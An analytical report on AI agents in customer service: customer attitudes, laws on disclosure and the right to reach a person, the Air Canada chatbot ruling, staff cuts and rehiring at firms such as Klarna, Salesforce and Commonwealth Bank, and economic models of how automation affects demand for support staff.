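Many customers say they resist dealing with AI. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) covers a poll by Parloa, another seller of AI agents, in which more than half of 1,001 US adults said they had tried to get round a chatbot. *This global survey reveals a brutal truth about AI in CX* (Dorman, 2026) summarises a survey of 6,000 consumers, in which 82% had asked for a person instead of AI and 31% said they would hang up at once on an AI agent. This is probably the survey that AnswerConnect, an answering service that sells human receptionists, commissioned in April 2026.

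The 82% counts anyone who has ever asked for a person, so it can be high even if customers rarely ask. Someone who asks in one contact out of twenty has an 82% chance of having asked at least once after 34 contacts. A firm needs to know how often customers ask per contact. Customers' dislike of an AI agent doesn't always create extra work. Chats that Taobao's AI agent finished alone got low ratings, but Wang and colleagues found no clear rise in repeat contacts.

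Asking for a person can also be a sensible way to save time. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of how customers choose between a chatbot and a person, separates two reasons for avoiding chatbots. Some people dislike dealing with software, while others expect a "cold" transfer, in which the chatbot fails and they have to start again. Suppose it takes ten minutes to queue for a person and solve the problem, and four minutes to try the chatbot. If the chatbot succeeds half the time, trying it first takes nine minutes on average, but half the customers who try it waste four minutes. At a 40% success rate, trying it first saves no time on average. If the chatbot passes on what it has learnt and this shortens the conversation with the person by four minutes, the average at a 50% success rate falls to seven minutes. A firm can therefore reduce the reluctance caused by cold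 transfers by improving its handovers, even if it does nothing about customers' dislike of software.

Customers' choices suggest that they object more to companies' chatbots than to AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. For help with a service problem, they were about three times as likely to use an outside product such as ChatGPT as to use the company's own chatbot. Use of outside AI had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots hadn't changed since 2022. Some of these people no longer need to contact the firm, which reduces its staff's work without the firm buying anything.

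In the same survey, half the customers said AI made their contacts easier, and 87% said it was essential that firms using AI offer a way to reach a person. Customers unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds, according to a Gartner interview about the results.

### Does the dislike cost enough to matter?

Consumers often say in surveys that they would leave a company over its use of AI. SurveyMonkey cites a survey by Kinsta, a web-hosting company, in which half of consumers said they would cancel a service that was solely AI-driven. Evidence of actual losses is much harder to find. The retail platform's AI agent sold about as much as staff did. The debt collection study did find lasting harm, but it involved calls that people generally dislike.

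In the earlier cost comparison, an AI agent that resolved 60% of contacts with no errors saved $1.05 a contact compared with AI assistance, or $10,500 on 10,000 contacts. If each lost customer would have brought in $50 of profit, the firm is worse off with the AI agent once more than 210 customers leave because of it. If each would have brought in $2,000, as a bank's customers might, losing six is enough. The bank might never notice those six departures, because far more than six customers in 10,000 leave for other reasons.

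Customers also need to be able to switch to a business that still uses human staff. In the 6,000-person survey, 79% said they would choose a business with a human receptionist over an otherwise comparable one without one. That preference puts more pressure on a local plumber than on an electricity supplier whose rivals all use AI agents. So the first firm in a market to automate probably takes the biggest risk of losing customers, and the risk falls as more firms follow.

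Some firms have gone ahead despite the surveys. The car rental company Hertz sends half of its phone contacts to an AI voice system and has cut its cost per call by more than half, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents* (2026). Staff still take the other half, so the saving presumably refers to the calls that AI handles. But in a separate Gartner survey from early 2026, only 24% of customer service leaders could demonstrate positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Gartner analyst Eric Keller attributes this more to a mismatch with customers' expectations than to the technology, though a survey of leaders can't show whether he is right.

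### Paying to reach a person

Firms can charge extra for human service if customers will pay for it. Fortune reports that 40% of consumers would pay a premium to bypass a bot, and 42% said something similar in the Kinsta survey. Medallia, which sells customer-feedback software, surveyed over 1,500 consumers in five countries. More than two-thirds expected machines to provide basic service and people to become a feature of premium service, according to the trade news site CX Dive.

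A firm is more likely to put human contact into a more expensive plan or reserve it for its most valuable customers than to charge for each conversation with a person, which would look bad whenever the AI agent had just failed. This keeps the customers who care most about reaching a person and moves the rest to software. It also gives the firm a reason not to make the free service too good, because customers who are happy with the AI agent won't upgrade. Staff would keep only as much work as the premium customers need.

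Firms could also offer customers a discount for accepting AI. More than 30% of the UK respondents said they would use organisations that cut prices by automating customer contact, and the share was 45% in London and 20% in Scotland. But the discount would be small. On the figures above, automating contact with a customer who gets in touch three times a year would save the firm about $3 a year, and few people would change supplier for that.

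### Disclosure and the right to reach a person

Spain has gone furthest in making access to a person a legal right. Its customer service act, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), forbids firms from making automatic answering systems the only way to reach them. Customers who phone or write online can ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and firms must answer 95% of these requests, on average, within three minutes. The law covers basic services such as energy, water and passenger transport, and other companies with at least 250 workers, over €50 million in annual turnover or over €43 million in assets. It applies wherever the support centre is. Banks and phone companies come mainly under their own sector laws, which also require access to a person.

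The act took effect on 28 December 2025. Its operative text gives twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide from the certification company Kiwa, puts the deadline at 28 December 2026. It is therefore too early to see any effect on staffing.

How many staff a firm must keep depends mostly on how many customers use their right to speak to a person. The staffing formula used earlier, with 100 six-minute calls an hour, gives some idea of the effect. If staff take every call, the firm needs 14 people to meet the Spanish standard. If an AI agent settles 98 of the calls, the firm still needs two, because one person would answer only about 87% of the remaining calls in time. The law would then allow the firm to cut 12 of the 14 jobs. If 30 callers ask for a person straight away and the AI agent settles the rest, the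 firm needs six.

The act also requires customer service to be free. A call may cost no more than a standard one, and the firm may not earn extra income from the service, directly or indirectly, at the customer's expense. These rules prohibit a fee for speaking to a person about a complaint, but it is less clear whether they also prohibit a more expensive plan with a faster support line.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives customers no general right to talk to a human, although *Is AI taking CX jobs?*, by Gamlem and Mitchell, says it does. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The start date set for this requirement is 2 August 2026. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance does give customers a limited right to deal with a person. If the seller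 uses online tools such as chatbots, customers can ask for a person before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the directive from June 2026.

Disclosure may matter more than it seems, because many people can't tell an AI from a person. In a May 2026 survey of 693 US consumers by the call-software company Invoca, two in three took an AI for a person, according to ZDNet Korea's *상담원, 사람인 줄 알았는데 AI* (2026). Yet 54% of people in SurveyMonkey's research felt confident they could spot a chatbot. A firm that must disclose its AI agent loses the benefit of that confusion, which was large in the 2019 loan-renewal experiment.

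The United States has proposals but no comparable federal law. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Gallego and Justice introduced in July 2025, would make firms say at the start of a contact that they are using AI and let customers ask for an immediate transfer to a person in the United States. As of April 2026, the government's record showed no action after the referral to committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

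The bill is much stricter on offshoring than on AI. An employer that moved a call centre abroad would go on a public list and, with some exceptions, lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans for up to five years, while one that replaced the same staff with an AI agent would only have to meet the disclosure and transfer requirements. The bill could therefore lead some firms to use AI agents instead of bringing the work home.

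The US telecoms regulator's plan has the same problem. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) proposed rules on foreign call centres and asked whether customers should be able to transfer to a US location. The Communications Workers of America, a union, objected that AI agents also threaten these jobs and called for a right to a human representative, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*.

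### Who pays when an AI agent is wrong?

The best-known ruling on this question is a small case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. It involved a passenger who had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told the passenger that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to an Air Canada web page, which said that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

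Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also held that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on the false statement. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

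The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it never produced. A firm with a clear disclaimer and evidence of careful testing might do better, at least where consumer law allows such disclaimers.

Firms are also responsible for wrong promises by their staff, so the ruling mostly removes an advantage that AI agents might have had. But a faulty instruction can make an AI agent give every customer the same wrong answer until somebody corrects it, while a confused representative misleads only the customers on one shift. Customers can also screenshot a chat, as this passenger did to prove the case. The award was about US$600, which the AI agent in the earlier example saves on roughly 570 contacts. Few customers would go to a tribunal over that amount, so a firm's expected cost depends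 mainly on how many people the mistake reaches and whether the firm refunds them readily.

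## What have employers done with their staff?

Most firms that use AI in customer service have not cut staff because of it. Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs* reports that 74% of organisations in Gartner's autumn 2025 survey used AI for at least one purpose in customer service, but only 20% had cut representatives because of it. The share was 21% in the later survey of 275 leaders that Gibson reported, from July and August 2026. Even if both samples were random, the true share could have risen by up to seven points between the surveys or fallen by up to five.

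Gibson also reports that organisations that cut representatives because of AI lost an average of 16.7% of them over the previous 18 months. If every organisation were the same size, cuts at 21% of them would have removed about 3.5% of the representatives in the survey (21% × 16.7%), or 2.3% a year.

The organisations aren't all the same size, and large ones recover the cost of preparing an AI agent sooner. If the organisations that cut were four times as large as the others, they would employ about half of all the representatives, and the loss would be nearly 9%. If they were half as large as the others, the loss would be 2%.

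The 3.5% also leaves out cuts that leaders don't attribute to AI. Forty-five per cent of the 275 reported a hiring freeze, so at least 24% had a freeze but no cut attributed to AI. If representatives leave at the Bureau of Labor Statistics' turnover rate of 11% a year, a complete freeze at those organisations would remove another 2.6% of representatives a year, more than the cuts leaders attribute to AI. Some of the freezes will have had other causes, and few firms stop hiring completely, but the unreported effect could easily be as large as the reported one.

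If the number of representatives fell by 2.3% a year, it would be 11% lower after five years and 21% lower after ten. Ashish Nagar, who runs the contact-centre software company Level AI, predicts a decline of 10% to 30% over five to ten years (Carey, 2026, *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents*). Both estimates may be too low if AI agents keep improving as fast as they have since 2025.

Twenty per cent of the 275 leaders were using forced reductions. In the 2025 survey, 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to make them by the end of March 2027. The questions in the two surveys differed, and the later survey took place only about ten months into the 18 months those plans covered, so the plans could still be on schedule. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of organisations would abandon their plans to reduce the customer service workforce. It reported at the same time that 95%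 of 163 leaders planned to keep human staff. That figure gives little indication of how many staff they would keep, since a firm that went from 100 representatives to ten would also count.

### How many come back?

In February 2026 Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. In the summer survey, 7% of leaders said their organisations had rehired after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Since 21% had cut staff because of AI, at most a third of those organisations had rehired. The share may be lower, because some of the earlier reductions may have had nothing to do with AI. The survey also counts a firm that rehires one person the same as a firm that rehires a hundred.

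A newer forecast, from Gartner (2026), counts people instead of companies and covers all occupations. Gartner expects that by 2029, employers who don't improve their workforce planning will have rehired 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The other 70% won't get their jobs back, though newspapers are likely to read the forecast as a warning that AI layoffs fail. If the 30% applied to the service survey, the loss would fall from 3.5% of representatives to about 2.5%.

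Gartner sells advice to the kind of managers who answer these surveys, and its releases direct clients to its reports on how to manage the change. The managers may also prefer to describe a cut as a redesign. A British survey found more cuts, though it asked technology leaders about all kinds of staff. About a third had cut jobs in favour of AI, and 55% of those thought they had acted too quickly, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

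### Klarna

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, is probably the most quoted example of a company that replaced staff with AI and then regretted it. In 2024 it said that its AI agent could do the work of 700 representatives, an estimate of workload that people have often repeated as a count of lost jobs. According to HR Dive, a trade news site, Klarna paused hiring and laid off customer service staff, then began to recruit representatives again in 2025. It kept the AI agent. ITPro describes a plan to let customers choose between basic AI support and a premium service with human staff. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has since called human help a "VIP experience".

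Klarna's total headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025 while its revenue grew by 104%, and Klarna credits "AI-enabled productivity". The headcount covers all staff, so it doesn't show what happened in customer support or how many leavers AI replaced. Many technology companies had also just hired heavily when the period began. Parameter, a stock-market news site, puts Klarna's natural attrition at up to 20% a year. At 20%, a company that replaced nobody would shrink by 49% in three years, so Klarna could have reached its figure almost entirely by leaving vacancies unfilled.

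Spending on service is a better guide, and it has gone up. Klarna spent $53 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists the cost for the second quarter of 2026 as $58 million, up 14% from $51 million.

Revenue rose by 27% over the same year, or by 18% without a $69 million gain from selling loans, which brings in no new customers to serve. Revenue outgrew service costs by more in the first half of 2026, when service costs rose by 10% and revenue rose by 27%, again excluding gains from loan sales.

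Klarna's support costs have risen, though more slowly than its business has grown. A company that had permanently replaced most of its representatives would normally spend less. But these costs cover more than support staff and probably include Klarna's spending on AI, so the rise doesn't prove that many people came back.

### Salesforce

Salesforce had about 9,000 support staff when its AI agent, Agentforce, began answering questions on the company's help site in early 2025. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, first said that about half of them could move to other jobs such as sales development (Martin, *Half of Salesforce's 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be "Redeployed"*). By September, he had told a podcast, "I've reduced it from 9,000 heads to about 5,000" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*).

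Salesforce then softened its account. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, the company said that it was handling fewer support cases, no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, and had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. A later Salesforce article also puts the number moved in the hundreds. Even if 900 people moved, about 3,100 of the 4,000 job cuts remain unexplained.

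Unfilled vacancies could account for the fall in Salesforce's support staff only if people were leaving quickly. About eight months passed between the AI agent's launch and Benioff's remark. In that time, about 3,600 of 9,000 people would have left at the industry's estimate of 60% turnover a year, and about 660 at 11%. Experienced support engineers probably leave at closer to the lower rate, so Salesforce may also have dismissed people or ended contracts, or the fall may have started before the launch.

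Benioff also said that the AI agent and the staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores, and that the company had cut 44% of the team. But if the staff's 1.5 million conversations covered those eight months, each person handled only a little more than one per working day, so support engineers must have been dealing with long technical cases. If the AI agent's conversations had been equally demanding, it would have done the work of about 7,000 people, and Salesforce could have cut far more than 4,000 jobs. Many of its conversations were probably short questions whose answers customers would otherwise have looked up themselves.

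Salesforce also sells Agentforce, so each of these statements is also an advertisement. Its later article gives a resolution rate of 63% over 2.6 million conversations, down from the 85% that Martin mentions. The support team did shrink, though Salesforce's description of its workforce changes as "Reshaping, Not Reducing" may be fair for the company as a whole.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

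At the end of July 2025, Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That reduction is too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes six minutes, a full-time representative who spends 28 hours a week on calls would handle about 280 of them, so 2,000 calls are the work of about seven people. The average call would have to last 38 minutes to justify the full cut.

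The Finance Sector Union disputed the claim. Its members reported that calls were increasing, that the bank was offering overtime, and that team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. A few weeks later the bank withdrew the cuts. It conceded that the cuts were an "error" and let the 45 workers choose between staying, moving to another post, and leaving with a payment, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Australia's CBA reverses call center job cuts after union backlash*.

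The bank's next cut, in 2026, was much larger. Hundreds of people who answered its customers' chats from near Johannesburg lost their jobs at Nutun, an outsourcing provider. Current and former Nutun employees told Bloomberg that AI had taken a growing share of their work as the bank scaled back the contract, according to Capital Brief's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*. One person familiar with the operation expected savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. By May the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without staff, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

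No public source gives the starting resolution rate, but the last gains affect staff most, because a rise from 80% to 90% halves the number of chats left for people. The workers' accounts are consistent with the bank's own figures, making this the best-documented case of an AI agent taking over support jobs at a named company, although the details come from anonymous sources.

People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* reports the bank's response that it had hired more than 140 people in its Australian contact centres since the start of the year. These hires aren't necessarily extra jobs, though Carey describes them as added roles. At 11% turnover, an operation with 2,500 people has to hire about 140 every six months just to stay the same size. The bank may have moved some offshore work to Australia or only filled vacancies.

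### Uber, Microsoft and Hyatt

These three companies have also cut support jobs, but the connection to AI is looser. In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of its community operations team, which runs customer support. A spokesperson told reporters that the aims were to "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". Carey quotes an internal memo from the team's head, Megha Yethadka: "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes." Uber seems to be preparing to use more AI, but it hasn't said that AI already does the work of the people who left.

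Microsoft's support workforce, including contractors, has fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years. The figure comes from Bloomberg, and neither Carey nor Information Age gives a starting year or the number of contractors among the 10,000. Microsoft could have shrunk its support workforce that much in about two years just by not replacing people who left. It has automated part of its support, and it sells the platform behind Commonwealth Bank's chatbot, so AI probably explains some of the decline, but there is no good way to tell how much.

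Hyatt cut 30% of its in-house support staff in the Americas in 2025 and says the decision was unrelated to AI. It does use AI to change reservations and send receipts, and Pat Nestor, who leads its AI work, said cutting support costs was "clearly a driver". Carey argues that when a company automates the work its staff do and then shrinks the staff, the effect on workers is real whatever the company calls it. But the cuts were to "in-house" staff, so Hyatt could have handed the work to an outsourcing provider, in which case the jobs moved before any AI agent took them.

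### Who left first

| Company | Who left | How | Evidence that AI took over the work | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | About half of all staff, 2022–25 | Unfilled vacancies, some layoffs | Mostly the company's word | Some representatives |
| Salesforce | About 4,000 of 9,000 support staff | Unfilled vacancies, moves, the rest unclear | Company figures for its own product | Nothing announced |
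| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | 45 staff in Australia | Redundancy | Weak, and the union disputed it | All 45 posts |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2026 | Hundreds of contractors near Johannesburg | Smaller outsourcing contract | Fairly strong | Nothing there, 140 hires in Australia |
| Uber | 10% of the support operation | Job cuts | Weak | Nothing announced |
| Microsoft | About 10,000 of 50,000 | Not public | Weak | Nothing announced |
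| Hyatt | 30% of in-house staff in the Americas | Job cuts | None, and Hyatt denies it | Nothing announced |

Commonwealth Bank cut 45 of its own staff and later hundreds of contractors, but only the 45 got their jobs back. By the second cut, the AI agent had improved and was handling chats instead of calls, so quality explains part of the difference. The 45 also had a union, a tribunal to complain to and national press attention, while the contractors worked for another company, whose contract the bank could shrink. A firm that wants to cut support work with the least trouble will start by using fewer contractors and leaving vacancies unfilled. Klarna, Salesforce and the bank all did one or the other.

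Reversals are a poor measure of whether AI can do the job. The public hears about a reversal when a firm has dismissed people who can object. If a firm instead leaves posts empty and service suffers, it advertises for staff again, and nobody reports that as a reversal.

### Did AI cause the cuts?

Leaders who say they cut staff "because of AI" may mean that AI took over the work, that they expect it to, or that they needed the money to pay for it. Emily Potosky, who researches customer service at Gartner, told HR Dive that where AI played a part in layoffs, firms were mostly raising money to invest in AI, "hoping for success down the line".

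Gartner's summer survey supports her more than its headline suggests. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* that only 4% of the organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI. Since 21% had cut staff because of AI, at least four in five of those that cut had not yet seen the expected return. Their AI agents may still have been useful, since leaders may have promised their boards too much. But few of these organisations can have waited for the results before cutting staff.

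Attributing layoffs to AI can make them look like modernisation and help a company sell its products or shares. Salesforce and Microsoft sell AI, and Klarna, which went public in September 2025, wanted investors to see it as an AI company. Potosky and a colleague reviewed layoff reports and Gartner's own surveys and concluded that most layoffs in 2025 had nothing to do with AI. The larger causes were US government cutbacks, the state of the economy, and firms undoing the heavy hiring of 2021 and 2022. Employers cited AI for fewer than 55,000 of the job cuts announced across all industries in 2025, according to the job-placement firm Challenger.

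That count covers only announcements, so it would normally miss both Salesforce's unfilled vacancies and the jobs lost at Nutun.

Firms also have reasons to play down their use of AI, so their denials deserve about as much trust as their boasts. Customers say they dislike AI, unions organise against it, and the remaining staff have to train and supervise it. One of the 45 Commonwealth Bank workers, who had been there for 25 years, had helped to test the chatbot before losing the job.

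Press reports can make it unclear how many job cuts AI has caused. Commonwealth Bank announced about 120 further job cuts in 2026, but the abstract of *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) mentions six positions that automation directly affected. The others may have been cut for ordinary business reasons. *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* (CXM) describes Sky's 2,000 contact-centre cuts in 2025 as part of an AI-led restructuring, but without a similar breakdown, no one can say how many of those jobs were lost to AI.

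### Do firms want fewer people or more capacity?

Firms may prefer to replace staff and be waiting until AI agents are good enough, or they may mainly want to handle more customers with the people they have. The evidence supports either view.

Gartner's analysts favour the second view, and most of the survey answers fit it. Besides the 55% with stable staffing and more customers in 2025, 71% of leaders in the 2026 survey were moving representatives into other customer service roles, 39% were moving them to other parts of the business, and more than half had hired specialists to support AI. In the 2025 survey, 85% were adding tasks to frontline jobs. But these figures count organisations, so a firm that moves three people into new roles and leaves fifty vacancies unfilled counts the same as one that retrains everybody.

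A Salesforce article says that keeping people almost always costs less than letting them go, and profiles three support engineers who moved successfully into new jobs. But by Benioff's figures, for every person the company redeployed, at least three others left the support team in some other way.

The reversals fit the first view better. Commonwealth Bank and Klarna cut staff before the software was ready and took people back when it fell short. The bank cut staff again once its chatbot could handle most chats. Potosky advises against fast cuts but told HR Dive that leaders "are still going to have to reduce headcount over time", because staff are the largest cost for most of them.

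Cuts have barely spread as AI agents have improved, though, which suggests that quality isn't the only thing holding firms back. The best score on Sierra's voice benchmark more than doubled between August 2025 and April 2026, while the share of organisations that had cut staff because of AI went from 20% to 21%. This is probably partly because firms change slowly. Nagar blames the work of connecting AI agents to old company systems ("It's the API, not the AI"), and a better language model does little to speed that up. Outsourcing contracts also run for years, and a hiring freeze takes time to reduce headcount.

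The evidence best fits the view that firms want to automate customer contacts but have no fixed plan for their staff. Whether they hire, keep or cut staff depends on how much new work arrives and how hard it is to let people go. In the same half-year, Commonwealth Bank hired in Australia and cut the contract in Johannesburg. A firm whose enquiries grow by 10% a year can give the extra ones to an AI agent without dismissing anyone. If enquiries are flat, the AI agent leaves representatives with less to do, and the firm has to find them other work or employ fewer.

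## When does replacing staff reduce the total demand for them?

Enquiries may rise after a firm brings in an AI agent, because cheaper and faster service can attract more of them. The effect on employment depends on whether this extra work makes up for the work the AI agent takes away. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the model that most economists now use to compare the two effects.

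The model treats a service as a list of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work, which is the displacement effect. But the firm's costs also fall, so it can sell more and needs more people for the tasks that machines still can't do, which is the scale effect. Customers who pay less also have more to spend elsewhere, which creates work in other industries. Firms also invent new tasks that people do better than machines, such as writing an AI agent's instructions. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

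Workers' total pay equals the value of what the firm produces times their share of it. Automation always cuts that share, so pay falls unless the value rises enough. In the earlier cost comparison, a contact costs $5 of staff time and the AI agent costs $1. Without the agent, a hundred contacts cost $500, all of which goes to staff. If the agent resolves half of them and the rest take 20% more work, the same hundred cost $400, of which staff get $300.

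Workers are therefore hurt most by a technology that is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces as many people as a much cheaper one but saves too little to create much new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies", and automated customer service is one of their examples. In 2019 that meant phone menus and simple chatbots, which today's AI agents easily outperform. But the saving also depends on the wage, so an AI agent that replaces offshore staff who cost $1.50 per contact may still be a so-so technology.

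New tasks have offset displacement in the past, though less so recently. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand, measured by total pay, by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%. They infer both effects from changes in workers' share of each industry's income that wages and other input prices don't explain. Other causes of those changes, such as weaker unions, may therefore account for part of the gap between the two effects.

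### How much would demand have to grow?

In the example, staff work per contact falls to 60% of its old level (half the contacts, each with 20% more work). Volume must therefore rise by 67% to keep everyone employed. How likely that is depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1, a lower price leaves total spending unchanged. Above 1, people spend more in total when the price falls. In symbols:

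new volume / old volume = (old price / new price)^elasticity

If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls from $5 to $4, and volume rises by 67% only if the price elasticity of demand is about 2.3. If AI assistance instead makes staff 15% faster, the cost falls to $4.45 and volume has to rise by only 15% to keep demand for staff from falling, which takes an elasticity of about 1.2.

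| What the firm uses | Staff work per contact | Rise in volume that keeps all staff | Elasticity this takes | Staff work left if the elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | 87% | 15% | 1.2 | 98% |
| AI agent, resolves 40% | 72% | 39% | 3.9 | 78% |
| AI agent, resolves 50% | 60% | 67% | 2.3 | 75% |
| AI agent, resolves 60% | 48% | 108% | 1.9 | 71% |
| AI agent, resolves 80% | 24% | 317% | 1.7 | 55% |
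| AI agent, resolves 95% | 6% | 1,567% | 2.1 | 23% |

The elasticity has to exceed 1 in every row because any charge for the AI makes the cost of a contact fall more slowly than the staff work in it. If the AI were free, both would fall at the same rate, and an elasticity of 1 would be enough. A cheaper AI agent therefore helps staff if it resolves no more contacts than before. At $0.25 a contact instead of $1, the elasticity required for the agent that resolves half is only 1.2.

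Demand has to be more elastic to keep total demand for staff from falling if the firm keeps some of the saving as profit. If it passes on half, the elasticity has to be about 4.8. If the AI agent saves nothing, as may happen where it replaces cheap offshore staff, there is no price cut to attract more customers.

People who expect AI to create work often appeal to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, recounts his argument that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so spread its use. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the argument carries over to jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and technology can't easily replace the workers. The analogy suits AI assistance quite well, because an assisted representative still handles every contact, just as an efficient engine still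 burned coal. It suits AI agents less well, because they can handle contacts without a representative, like an engine that runs on something other than coal.

Demand may also become less responsive to price over time. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of the US textile, steel and car industries and found that employment grew along with productivity for a century or more. Demand was highly elastic at first, but once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further productivity gains cut jobs.

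### Who pays for a support contact?

Most customers don't pay separately for support, so the firm has no support price to cut. Spain's customer service act requires the firms it covers to provide support for free. A firm could still pass its savings on through the price of its product, but the effect would be small. If support makes up 5% of the product's price, passing on a 20% saving on support lowers that price by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, the firm sells 2% more and still needs about 39% less staff work.

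The growth argument is much more likely to hold once customers' time is counted. For someone who values an hour at $20, spending 12 minutes to get an answer uses $4 worth of time. If an AI agent cuts this to three minutes, that falls to $1, and contacts would rise by 67% at an elasticity of only 0.37. The head of Zendesk, who reported contacting companies ten times in a week, may be an early example of this increase.

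However, the firm pays for all these contacts, and support brings in no extra income directly. In the example, 167 contacts at $4 cost it $667, a third more than before. A firm will accept the extra cost if better service wins customers. Otherwise it has good reason to make itself harder to contact, or to fix whatever customers keep asking about.

The extra contacts also have to require human staff. The 67% figure holds only if new contacts are as difficult as the old ones, but customers who write in because it has become easy probably have easier questions. If the AI agent resolves 80% of the new contacts and still half of the old ones, the firm needs 167% more contacts to keep all its staff.

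### The case for growth, and the case against

The best argument that AI agents could increase demand for staff is that firms now limit service because people are expensive. They close at night, support only two languages, make callers wait, and offer no help to customers who haven't bought yet. When the retail platform that Fang and colleagues studied tried an AI agent for those customers and let it escalate to staff, the staff got new work. Every escalation from a new service like this adds to the demand for staff, whatever share of conversations the agent resolves itself.

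Shorter queues would add less work than people might expect. Under the staffing formula used earlier, handling 100 six-minute calls an hour takes at least 11 people, and callers then wait about four minutes on average. With 14 people they wait about 16 seconds. Nearly eliminating the queue would therefore require a one-time increase in staff of about a quarter.

The best argument against growth is that hardly anyone wants to contact support for its own sake. People want a working product and a correct bill, so demand for support is naturally limited, whereas demand for cloth or cars grew for decades before levelling off. New services help staff only while the AI agent can't run them alone. As the agent improves, it escalates less work on old and new services alike. At a 95% resolution rate, the firm would need nearly 17 times as many contacts to keep its staff busy.

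The case against growth looks stronger for support. Customers get support free, so even an elasticity of 1 seems generous, and at that elasticity an AI agent that resolves half of contacts leaves only three-quarters of the staff work. Sales is different because an extra call can pay for itself. In the earlier example with 10,000 names, salespeople spend 80% less time per name once AI makes the opening calls. If AI calling costs about $0.16 a name, the cost per name falls from $1.04 to $0.37, and the firm would need an elasticity of about 1.5 to keep its whole sales team. A firm that has never called most of its old enquirers could plausibly reach that elasticity, although the names it adds will usually be less likely to buy.

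### A labour market with AI workers in it

In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulates the same forces in a job market where AI systems apply alongside people. The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. In every period, a person finds at most about one opening, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and prefer the person if the cost is equal. They add positions when these look profitable. They dismiss a person when an AI system would save more over the next 12 periods than the dismissal costs. Fofanah ran each version 30 times, with and without AI.

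When AI cost 70% of the human wage and the elasticity of demand was 2, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points and about 12 fewer people had jobs. Dismissals accounted for about seven of these lost jobs and reduced hiring for five. Most dismissed workers found work again. Unemployment rose more when demand was less elastic, by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5 compared with 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4.

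When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points and nearly 28 fewer people had jobs. Firms had expanded to 312 positions when AI was cheap, and people got some of the new ones. With expensive AI, firms had only 277 positions, and AI systems still got many of the openings because they applied every period and always passed the screening. Even when Fofanah cut their applications to one per period, unemployment rose by 8.5 points.

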